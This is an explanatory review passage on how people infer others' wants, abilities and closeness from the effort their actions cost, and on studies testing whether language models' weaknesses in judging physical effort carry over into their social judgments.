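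A model that learned about effort from a robot's body could also misjudge what is hard for people. A wheeled robot could easily travel a hundred metres along a smooth corridor but could not climb a single step. Even people know only their own effort first-hand. In Warren's experiment, people with longer legs judged higher steps climbable. To advise an 80-year-old with a suitcase, a model would have to estimate that person's effort, as a young adult would.

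## How do people infer what others want from the costs they pay?

People also work out what others want by estimating how much effort their actions take. Suppose one friend helps carry a sofa up two flights of stairs and another holds the front door open. Most people would see the carrying as stronger evidence of friendship because it is much harder. Working out a person's wants, beliefs, abilities or relationships from what they do is called social inference.

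Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, argue that people make such inferences from an early age, using a simple theory of how others choose. In this theory, a person picks the option with the best balance of expected reward against cost. The calculus is "naive" because it is an everyday theory, not a scientific one. People could use it to explain one another's decisions even if it were wrong about how they decide.

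The theory implies that some choices reveal more than others. If someone climbs to the top shelf for an orange when an apple is within reach, they probably like oranges a lot more. If they take the apple, they may prefer apples or may just not want to climb. Refusals reveal more when the thing refused takes little effort to get. Someone who turns down something within easy reach probably doesn't value it much, but someone who turns down a hard climb might still have liked what was at the top.

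### Working backwards from a choice

The theory can be written as a short calculation. If R is the reward from an outcome and C is the cost of the action that brings it about, the utility of the action is

U = R − C

People don't always pick the option with the highest utility, so the theory gives each action a probability:

P(action) ∝ exp(βU)

The number β sets how reliably a person picks the best option. When β is zero they choose at random, and when it is high they almost always pick it.

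An observer sees the action but not the reward, and has to work backwards using Bayes' rule:

P(R | action) ∝ P(action | R) × P(R)

P(R) is how likely the observer thought those rewards were before seeing the choice. P(action | R) is how likely someone with those rewards would be to act this way, and it depends on what the observer thinks the action costs. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, call this method inverse planning because it reverses the usual process of choosing an action to reach a goal, working back from an action to the goals that would make it a sensible choice.

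For example, suppose café A is around the corner and costs 1 to reach, café B is up a hill and costs 4, and β is 1. An observer thinks a stranger is equally likely to prefer B or to be indifferent.

| | Utility of A | Utility of B | Chance of going to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers B (values A at 2, B at 8) | 2 − 1 = 1 | 8 − 4 = 4 | e⁴ / (e¹ + e⁴) ≈ 95% |
| Indifferent (values both at 5) | 5 − 1 = 4 | 5 − 4 = 1 | e¹ / (e⁴ + e¹) ≈ 5% |

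The stranger walks up the hill to B. Since the two kinds of person were equally likely to begin with, the probability that this one prefers B is

0.953 / (0.953 + 0.047) ≈ 95%

Now suppose the observer treats both walks as free. Someone who prefers B would then go there 99.8% of the time, and an indifferent person would go there half the time. The same choice now gives

0.998 / (0.998 + 0.5) ≈ 67%

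The two observers saw the same choice and agree about how people choose and what each kind of person likes. They disagree only about the walk, yet one is nearly certain and the other has little more than a hunch. A smaller physical error has a smaller effect. An observer who knows that B is harder to reach but puts the effort at 2 instead of 4 would be about 79% sure.

Ignoring cost can also make an observer infer a preference from little evidence. Suppose the stranger goes to café A, the closer one, and the observer wants to know whether the stranger is indifferent or prefers A, valuing it at 8 and B at 2. With the correct costs, the probability of a preference is only about 51%, because nearly everyone who was indifferent would also go to A. An observer who assumes neither walk takes any effort would again put it at 67%.

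### Mazes and food trucks

To test whether people reason this way, Baker and colleagues showed 16 adults animations of an "alien" moving through a maze toward one of three marked goals. Each animation paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. The researchers compared these ratings with a model in which the cost of each step was proportional to its length.

In one pair of mazes, the alien went around the end of a wall. When the wall was solid, viewers at first considered two of the goals about equally likely, because the path was close to the shortest route to either. When the wall had a gap, the alien made the same movements, but viewers thought one of those goals was much less likely, because an alien heading there could have taken the easier route through the gap. In the model that best matched people's ratings, the alien took efficient paths but occasionally changed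 its goal. This model matched the ratings better than a simple rule that the goal is whatever the alien last moved toward.

Later food-truck studies also examined how people infer beliefs. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) describes a hungry student who leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watched this judged that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find a Mexican truck behind the building. The scene contained no Mexican truck, but his detour made sense only if he had hoped for one.

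In the first experiment, 16 people watched 73 such scenes and rated how much the student liked each kind of food and what he had expected to find. In the second, 176 people saw a person's path but not the food carts, and had to work out where the carts were. They knew which food the person preferred, and that his two favourite carts might be closed.

The team compared people's average ratings with the predictions of a full inverse-planning model, in which every step had a small cost, and those of three simpler models. The table gives the correlations.

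| | What he likes | What he expected | Where the carts are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Walking is free | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| He always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The model that treats walking as effortless corresponds to the mistaken observer in the café example. It still predicted people's ratings of the student's tastes fairly well, but it almost completely failed to predict their ratings of what he had expected to find. If walking takes no effort, the student might as well look behind the building whatever he expects to find there, so his detour is not evidence of what he hoped to find.

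These results are good evidence that people take cost into account, but they don't show that people measure it precisely. The scenes fell into seven types, such as the student going straight to the near truck, or checking the far spot and coming back. Within a type, small changes in the layout hardly changed people's ratings of the student's tastes, though they did affect ratings of his expectations. So people probably needed only a rough sense of which route was longer to judge what he liked.

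The design of the tests also favoured the theory. The viewers could see the whole map, so the cost of every route was obvious. The team fitted β to people's answers and left out five scenes in which the student's path would make no sense for a rational person. The rule based on movement cues matched people's ratings of the student's expectations almost as well as the full model did, though the team had to refit the rule for each experiment.

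### What ten-month-olds expect

Adults have had years to learn how much effort walking and climbing take. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) tested whether 80 babies who could not yet jump or climb like the characters they watched would also infer how much a character wants a goal from the effort it makes to reach it.

In the first of three experiments, 24 babies watched an animated character start toward another shape, and then a barrier fell in its way. The character jumped a low barrier to reach one shape but would not jump a medium one. To reach the other shape, it jumped the medium barrier but would not jump a high one. It reached both shapes equally often but made more effort to reach the second. Both shapes then appeared at the same distance on flat ground, and the character approached one of them.

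Babies tend to look longer at events they don't expect. On average, the babies looked for 28.4 seconds when the character chose the shape it had made less effort to reach, and 21.8 seconds when it chose the other. They seem to have expected it to prefer the shape it had made more effort to reach.

The babies might have noticed only that one jump was longer or faster, so the second experiment used ramps of different steepness and kept distance and speed the same. In the third, the character jumped across gaps of different widths, so neither shape required it to go higher. The babies again looked longer when the character chose the shape it had made less effort to reach, by about four seconds with the ramps and nearly six with the gaps. No single visible feature, such as height or path length, explains all three results. Liu and colleagues conclude that babies represent cost as something more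 general, such as effort or force.

Looking times are indirect evidence, and the team predicted the direction of the result in the second and third experiments but not in the first. The babies may also have seen the gaps as dangerous, not just hard to cross, because they had first watched a ball roll off the edge of each one and shatter.

The findings bear on whether representing effort requires a body. The babies apparently judged the effort of actions they had never performed, so an observer doesn't need first-hand experience of an action to rank it as effortful. But babies lift their arms and balance against gravity, and they may draw on what that feels like, on an intuitive grasp of forces, or on both. The experiments can't separate these explanations, and Liu and colleagues leave the question open. *AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) later turned the same design into a test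 for machines.

### Ability, kindness and closeness

An observer can't tell from a single action both how much someone wants a thing and how hard it is for them to get. If Sally climbs a wall for a cookie, she may love cookies or may just find the wall easy to climb. An observer who knows how hard the wall is for her can work out how much she wants the cookie, and vice versa.

Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2014), in *I'd do anything for a cookie (but I won't do that)*, tested whether five- and six-year-olds consider effort when they infer what someone likes. A puppet, Ernie, chose a banana over a slice of watermelon when both were on a short box. When the banana was on a tall box that was tiring for him to climb, he took the watermelon. He had chosen each treat once, but 12 of 16 children said he liked the banana more. When the treats were beside the boxes and Ernie didn't have to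 climb, only seven of 16 said he preferred the treat he had chosen when the two were together.

Another experiment tested whether children could infer ability. The children learned that Cookie Monster preferred cookies to crackers and Grover liked both equally. With a cookie on the tall box and a cracker on the short one, both puppets took the cracker. When asked which puppet couldn't climb, 12 of 16 children chose Cookie Monster, who had a reason to climb but hadn't done so. When the experimenters swapped the puppets' roles and used clovers and daisies instead, 13 of 16 chose Grover. Neither puppet had tried to climb the tall box, so the children could judge ability only from the puppets' preferences and choices.

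Children could also set up a test of ability themselves. When the experimenters asked them to place the two treats to find out whether a puppet could climb, 14 of 16 children put the puppet's favourite on the tall box. This made sense because the puppet would have no reason to climb if its favourite were on the short box.

Judgments of kindness also seem to depend on how hard it would be to help. In their 2016 review, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which two-year-olds watched one puppet activate a musical toy on the first try and another succeed only after several tries. At first, the toddlers thought the more skilful puppet was nicer. Then both puppets refused to help a parent with the toy. The toddlers still preferred to play with the more skilful puppet, but judged the less skilful one nicer, presumably because helping would have been harder for it.

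An observer who misjudged how hard a task is for someone would also misjudge their refusal to do it. Someone who thinks a sofa is light might decide that a friend who won't help carry it is selfish, when the friend is worried about a bad back. Someone who overestimates the weight would think an unhelpful friend was being reasonable.

*Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) extends the same reasoning to relationships by counting social discomfort as a cost alongside physical effort. For instance, two people who take bites from the same burrito are probably close, but an observer can be less sure of this if getting a knife to cut it would have been a lot of trouble.

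### When people don't weigh costs

The theory can mislead an observer when the person isn't weighing costs. Someone may walk up the hill to café B because they have gone there every morning for years. Suppose the observer in the café example adds a third kind of person, who always goes to B out of habit, and starts by considering all three kinds equally likely. After seeing the stranger at B, the observer should conclude that a preference is only about 48% likely and habit is 50% likely.

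Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, found that people are slow to consider habit when they predict someone's route. They showed 264 adults a map on which a commuter took the same way home two or eight times before a shortcut opened. Among those who had seen two trips, 94% predicted that the commuter would take the shortcut, compared with 86% of those who had seen eight. Real people are less alert to shortcuts than these predictions imply. In an earlier study of virtual mazes that the team cites, most participants missed half of the available shortcuts after nine repetitions.

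People do allow for habit in other situations. In another experiment, an office worker learned that a door would jam if he turned its knob anticlockwise. On a scale from 0 (definitely anticlockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise), people's predictions of which way he would turn it averaged 83 if his knobs at home turned clockwise and 41 if they turned anticlockwise. When he turned it the wrong way and trapped a colleague, people blamed him less if he had the anticlockwise habit, with average ratings of 48 out of 100 instead of 69.

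Observers can also be wrong about what counts as a cost. Some people enjoy walking uphill, and for them the effort is part of the reward. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that observers assume by default that actions are costly and outcomes rewarding, and look for other explanations when that assumption doesn't fit. People also act on the costs and rewards they expect, and those expectations may be wrong. Four-year-olds seem to understand this. When two puppets chose the same unfamiliar fruit and one said "yuck" after tasting it, the children could tell which puppet had never tried it.

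Observers also probably don't carry out anything like the café calculation in their heads. The formulas describe the problem an observer has to solve, and *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), which presents a related model, notes that people may approximate the answer by other means. Chen and colleagues suggest that observers consider only a few relevant alternatives, because comparing every possible action would take a great deal of computation. An observer could also rely on a rule of thumb, such as "people go to more trouble for things they like". That rule would be enough in the café example if the observer knew that the hill was the harder walk.

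## Do physical reasoning gaps carry over to social inference?

People judge one another partly by how much effort their actions take, so a language model that misjudges effort could also misjudge people. The claim that physical gaps "carry over" to social inference can mean several things. It can mean that models with poor physical reasoning also tend to have poor social reasoning, or that a model uses the same internal mechanisms for both, so that damage to one would also damage the other. It can also mean that a model gets a social judgment wrong because it relies on a wrong physical estimate.

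One of these possibilities can be true without the others. For example, a model could handle physical and social questions with separate parts, and a bad estimate of effort could still distort its answers about someone. For a person who asks a chatbot about a friend's behaviour, this possibility matters most, and it is also the hardest to test.

### Models that are weak at both

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested models on 46 written tasks, including nine about physics and nine about people. In one physical task, models judge whether an object such as a rubber duck or an iron chain will float. In one social task, they read that Ali gives orders to Wei and decide whether Ali is Wei's boss or subordinate. The questions come in minimal pairs, and a model gets credit only if it answers both versions correctly, so guessing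 gives 25%.

A small version of GPT-2 scored 5% on the physical tasks and 9% on the social ones. It did worse than guessing because it tended to give the same answer to both versions of a task. Six much larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, averaged about 80% on both kinds of task.

Physical and social reasoning have therefore improved together, but so have nearly all other abilities. Scores on arithmetic, logic and code rose from 3% to 85% over the same range of models. A better test would compare many models of similar general ability, to see whether those with unusually poor physical reasoning also do unusually badly on social questions. Six models with similar scores are too few for that. Even a clear correlation would not establish the cause, since a model that often misinterprets questions would do badly at both.

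### Do they share neurons?

Han and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether language models are organised like the human brain, in which language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and reasoning about other people rely on largely different networks. Their remaining 28 tasks covered language (eight tasks) and formal reasoning (20). To find the neurons that matter for each task, they used a method called attribution patching:

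1. Take a minimal pair, such as sunlight on a calm lake, which reflects it, and sunlight on ploughed earth, which absorbs it.
2. Run both versions through the model and record each neuron's activation.
3. Calculate each neuron's gradient, which is how much a small change in its activation would shift the model from one answer toward the other.
4. Multiply the gradient by the difference in activation:

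   importance = (activation on original − activation on alternative) × gradient

5. Add up the scores for all the pairs in a task and keep the top 0.1% of neurons.

For example, a neuron with a gradient of 0.2 and activations of 3 for the lake and 1 for the earth would score 0.4. A neuron would score zero if it had no influence on the answer, however strongly it responded to lakes, or if it responded identically to both versions.

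On average, two tasks of the same kind shared 12.9% of their top neurons, and two tasks of different kinds shared 3.0%. (The percentage is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either.) The separation is substantial but incomplete. Tasks of different kinds still overlapped about 60 times as much as two random selections of 0.1% of neurons, which would share about 0.05%. Physical tasks overlapped most with the other kinds, at 4.7%.

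The importance scores are only estimates, so the team also disrupted the neurons directly. They took the top neurons for one task and ran the model on another. For each question, they replaced those neurons' activations with the ones from the opposite version of the question. If the neurons matter for the second task, this should push the model toward the wrong answer. The table shows the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

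| Kind of task | Disrupting its neurons: loss on other tasks of the same kind | Disrupting its neurons: loss on tasks of other kinds | Disrupting other kinds' neurons: loss on its tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

In every row, the loss is largest for tasks of the same kind, but the contrast is weakest for social tasks, where it is not statistically reliable in either direction. Social tasks lost 7.9 points when the team disrupted neurons from other social tasks, and about half as much when the neurons came from elsewhere.

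The 4.1-point loss from disrupting physical neurons is an average over language, formal and social tasks together. The table's other averages give a range for the social tasks alone. Suppose that physical neurons caused all the outside damage to formal and language tasks. The damage left over for social tasks would then be as small as possible. Counting every pairing of a source task with a target task, and using unrounded figures, it comes to

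(4.14 × 9 × 37 − 1.91 × 26 × 20 − 0.38 × 38 × 8) / (9 × 9) ≈ 3.3 points

If disrupting physical neurons instead caused all the damage to social tasks that came from outside the social neurons, the loss would be about 15 points. Both limits assume that disrupting one kind of neuron never improved another kind of task on average. Disrupting social neurons lowered scores on these tasks by 7.9 points, so physical neurons could matter either less or more than social ones for them. The study is therefore much better evidence that language is separate from reasoning than that physical and social reasoning are separate.

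The separation also depends on the choice of 0.1%. In one model, Qwen2.5-32B, disrupting the top 5% of neurons lowered scores by 43 points on tasks of the same kind and by 17 points on tasks of other kinds, so the separation was clearest among the most important neurons. Shared wording may account for some of the overlap within each kind, since seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template. Han and colleagues compared the tasks' wording in four ways and found that tasks of the same kind still shared more neurons than similar wording would predict.

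A bigger problem for the question of effort is that none of the nine social tasks requires the model to estimate how far someone walked or how hard they worked. In one, Ali goes to the gym every day, and the model has to say whether Ali wants to exercise or study. In others, it infers that someone who won a competition feels joyful, or that someone who sees a candle inside a bakery believes it is there. A model could answer all of these with neurons separate from those it uses for physical reasoning, and still need the physical ones to work out why someone climbed a hill. Han and colleagues suggest that researchers could use language models to study how such systems pass information to one another, but their experiments did not test this.

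### Judging goals from movement

Tests that combine physics with social judgment mostly use pictures. Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, made 500 animations called PHASE, in which two shapes move around a flat scene with walls, balls and coloured corners. The shapes differ in size and strength and can see only part of the scene. In one animation, the green shape is too large to get past a barrier, so the red shape brings a ball around to it and they carry the ball to a corner together. A viewer who didn't notice that the green shape couldn't fit might wonder why it waited.

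The team showed 100 of the animations to 200 people, who picked each shape's goal from 36 options and said whether the two shapes were friendly, neutral or adversarial. People chose the right goal 78% of the time and the right relationship 89% of the time.

Ying and colleagues compared these answers with those of SIMPLE, a program that does inverse planning with a physics simulator. SIMPLE guesses the shapes' goals, strengths and relationship, simulates what they would do, and compares the simulated movements with the real ones:

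P(observed movements | guess) = exp(−β × total distance between simulated and observed positions)

A guess is more probable when the distance is smaller. SIMPLE then revises its guesses, focusing on the moments when the simulation went wrong. Its probabilities correlated with people's choices at 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relationships. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model from 2025, performed worse than people, and its correlations were below 0.6.

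A version of the planner without physics received only simple facts, such as whether a shape was touching a ball. When the shapes had unrelated goals, it was good at recognising that their relationship was neutral, but it got only 35% of the goals right. If physical errors do affect social judgments, they may therefore harm judgments about someone's exact goal more than broad judgments about whether two people get along.

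Tug-of-war scenes are an exception, because two shapes pulling a ball toward different corners move together much as they would if they were carrying it. SocialGNN, a neural network trained on PHASE animations, got the relationship wrong in every scene of this type, often classifying the rivals as partners. SIMPLE got 91% right, because the shapes' movements were jerkier than they would be if both had the same destination.

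Ying and colleagues suggest that a lack of physical common sense could partly explain Gemini's errors. This is plausible, but Gemini also had to find and track the shapes in a video, while SIMPLE was given their exact positions. SIMPLE also appears to use the same kind of simulator that produced the animations, which would give it another advantage. People completed a tutorial and a quiz on how the shapes behave, while Gemini was not told that the shapes could see only part of the scene.

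Researchers could give Gemini the positions as text to test whether its errors come from perception or physical reasoning. Doing this helped Claude models only slightly in DominoBench, but it might help Gemini more. The Claude models were newer and looked at still drawings, and moving shapes may be harder to follow.

### Judging how hard a plan is

The shapes in PHASE have no arms or legs. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026) studied judgments about people with bodies, including judgments of difficulty. Their program, GenEA, plans by choosing an action, such as picking up a block, then working out how the body would move, and finally simulating the effects of gravity. Simulating gravity matters because removing one block can let another fall into place, which saves the builder a step.

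GenEA treats plans that take more energy as less likely:

P(plan) ∝ exp(−κ × cost)

The cost is the total kinetic energy of the movements, and κ sets how strongly the program weights its choice toward low-cost plans. This measure is close to physical cost, though it leaves out the effort of holding something still.

Shah and colleagues ran three experiments with 60 people each. In the first, people saw hands reaching for blocks and judged what the builder was trying to make, or saw the finished structure and judged which block the builder had picked up first. In the second, they judged whether the builder had used one hand or two. In the third, they rated how hard it would be for someone to cross a row of platforms by walking or jumping. GenEA's answers correlated with people's at 0.88, 0.93 and 0.91. GPT-5's answers to the same tests matched people's less closely.

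The platforms test whether a difficulty rating depends on physics. Seven pairs of scenes were identical except that some platforms were stone in one and wood in the other. Wooden platforms are lighter and more likely to topple, and both people and GenEA rated them harder to cross. A version of GenEA without the gravity simulation rated wood and stone the same. A system with that gap would also miss part of what can be inferred about the person crossing, because someone who crosses wobbly wooden platforms to fetch a friend's hat has taken more trouble than someone who crosses stone ones.

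Again, the language model had less information than GenEA or the human participants. GenEA received each object's exact shape, position and mass. In the difficulty experiment, people watched a video in which the camera moved around the platforms, and they could replay it. GPT-5's instructions describe a single image, which may not show the width of every gap. GPT-5 could therefore have misjudged the difficulty because it misread the image, lacked the knowledge that light platforms topple, or weighed the risks differently from people. Newer models may do better.

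The difficulty experiment also didn't ask anyone to judge what the crossing revealed about the person. A poor rating therefore shows only that a model gets wrong one of the inputs to that social judgment.

### When the effort is already known

Written problems remove the need to see anything, and a problem that states the effort removes the need to estimate it. Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, in *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, used an imaginary game show in which two contestants try to lift a box. The prompt gave the weight of the box and each contestant's strength, effort and force, which are related by

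force = strength × effort

Strength is the most force a contestant can produce, and effort is the share of that force they use. A contestant with a strength of 10 who uses 50% effort produces a force of 5, as does one with a strength of 5 who uses 100%.

Xiang and colleagues tested three models from 2024 on 55 versions of the problem and compared the models' answers with people's answers from earlier studies. In one experiment, the models rated from 0 to 10 how much credit each contestant deserved if the team lifted the box, or how much blame if it failed. In another, they awarded bonuses.

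When two contestants produced the same force, people gave more credit and a bigger bonus to the weaker one, who had tried harder, while the models treated the two about equally. When two contestants made the same effort, people treated them about equally, but the models generally favoured the stronger one. Across all the problems, force best explained the models' answers. People's bonuses correlated with effort at 0.97 and 0.98. Their credit and blame also depended on how easily each contestant could have changed the result with more or less effort.

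The models had every physical fact they needed, so a wrong estimate of effort can't explain why they differed from people. They used the facts differently. A model that underrates a friend's help may estimate correctly how tiring the work was but give more weight to how much the friend got done.

Crediting force may be reasonable. An employer who pays by the box rewards output, and research cited by Xiang and colleagues found that young children also give more to partners who produce more. But effort is better evidence of how much someone wanted to help, which is usually what people want to know about a friend. Xiang and colleagues suggest that online text may emphasise results over effort, or that the models were poor at considering what might have happened, but they didn't test either explanation.

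The results also show that a model's judgments can correlate highly with people's even when the model reaches them by a different method. GPT-4's credit ratings correlated with people's at 0.90, because contestants who try harder often also produce more force. The difference appeared only in problems that held force or effort constant. Any test in which the person who made the most effort also achieved the most could miss a similar difference.

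The models gave each rating as a single number, and the researchers averaged the possible numbers, weighting each by its probability. Current models that reason before answering might consider effort more fully. Repeating the test on them would be easy, since the researchers have published the prompts.

### Using a language model's effort ratings

Language models can also supply the physical estimates and leave the social inference to another program. An early example, from 2023, is the neuro-symbolic inverse planning engine (NIPE), which drew social inferences from written descriptions. Ying and colleagues class it among systems that use pretrained models but represent situations and actions as symbols, and they question whether such systems can follow continuous movement.

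Chen and colleagues, who count social discomfort as a cost alongside effort, used a similar approach for everyday stories. In their story about two people sharing a burrito at a food truck, the knife for cutting it is nearby in one version and at another truck in the other.

The researchers had Llama-3.3-70B, a text-only language model, list other things the pair could have done. It then rated each action from 0 to 6 for how well it satisfied their goal, how much effort it took, and how much it exposed them to each other. An inverse-planning program combined the ratings into a utility:

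U = w₁ × desire × goal satisfaction − w₂ × effort − w₃ × exposure × (1 − intimacy)^γ

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each part matters, and γ sets how quickly closeness reduces discomfort. The program used the pair's choice to infer how much they wanted the food, how close they were, or how hard it would have been to fetch the knife.

The program's predictions closely matched the judgments of 1,554 people in six experiments, with correlations of about 0.99 both for stories about food and for stories about things like sharing a towel or revealing a secret. The effort ratings improved the match, because a simpler program that used only discomfort did not capture how a distant knife weakens the evidence of closeness. Without the discomfort term, the program couldn't infer closeness at all.

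People also inferred physical circumstances from social relationships. When two people in a formal relationship bit from the same burrito, observers were more likely to conclude that a knife would have been hard to get. A system that mistook colleagues for close friends might therefore misjudge the physical situation too, so errors in either kind of judgment can cause errors in the other.

These results are evidence that models trained on text can supply useful information about effort. Llama-3.3-70B's ratings helped predict what people would conclude about other people. But the stories required only rough ratings, because each had just two levels of effort, easy and hard. The model mainly had to recognise, for example, that a distant knife takes more work to fetch than a nearby one.

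The fitting process could also hide errors of scale. If the model rated every action twice as effortful as it should have, the fitted value of w₂ would be half as large, and the predictions would be the same. Chen and colleagues tested the program on stories they had left out of the fitting, which guards against memorising individual stories but would not reveal an error of scale. They also did not compare the effort ratings with people's, because their aim was to compare theories of human judgment. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the model could rank actions by effort, but weak evidence that it could estimate how much harder one was than another.

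Llama-3.3-70B also did not make the social judgments. The inverse-planning program was built to subtract effort from reward, and Xiang and colleagues' results suggest that a language model on its own might not use effort the same way.

### Testing whether a wrong estimate changes the judgment

A direct test would have the same model estimate the effort an action takes and judge the person doing it. Chen and colleagues' stories are a good starting point because they come in easy and hard versions and already have thousands of human judgments. Researchers could ask a model how close a relationship the two people at the food truck have, then ask in a separate conversation how much effort it would take to fetch the knife.

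New stories could vary effort more finely without stating it. In one, Sam could carry a box up four floors for a new neighbour, with pillows in the box in one version and books in the other. Both the model and people would rate how much Sam wanted to help, and separately estimate the weight of the box and how tiring the climb would be. Some versions would state the correct weight, and others would add an irrelevant clause instead, as in CORE-100.

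The pattern of answers would help to locate the fault:

| Estimate of effort | Judgment of Sam | Judgment after the story states the weight | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The physical error affected the social judgment |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The model had the estimate but didn't use it |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The model gives effort a different weight from people |
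| Wrong | Right | Right | The judgment rests on something else, such as Sam's being helpful at all |

If physical errors affect social judgments, a model that underestimates the weight of the books should also underestimate Sam's willingness to help, and one that overestimates the weight should overestimate Sam's willingness. Researchers could test this by stating a false weight and checking whether the judgment shifts as much as it does when the model misjudges the weight itself. The effects may be small, as they were for the café observer who underestimated the hill, so the experiment would need many stories.

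The same stories would fill the gap in Han and colleagues' set of tasks. Researchers could use attribution patching to find the neurons that distinguish the books from the pillows in questions about Sam's kindness, then check how many of them also matter for ordinary questions about weight. If those neurons supply the estimate of effort, disrupting them should change the model's judgment of Sam but not its judgment that Ali, who gives Wei orders, is Wei's boss.
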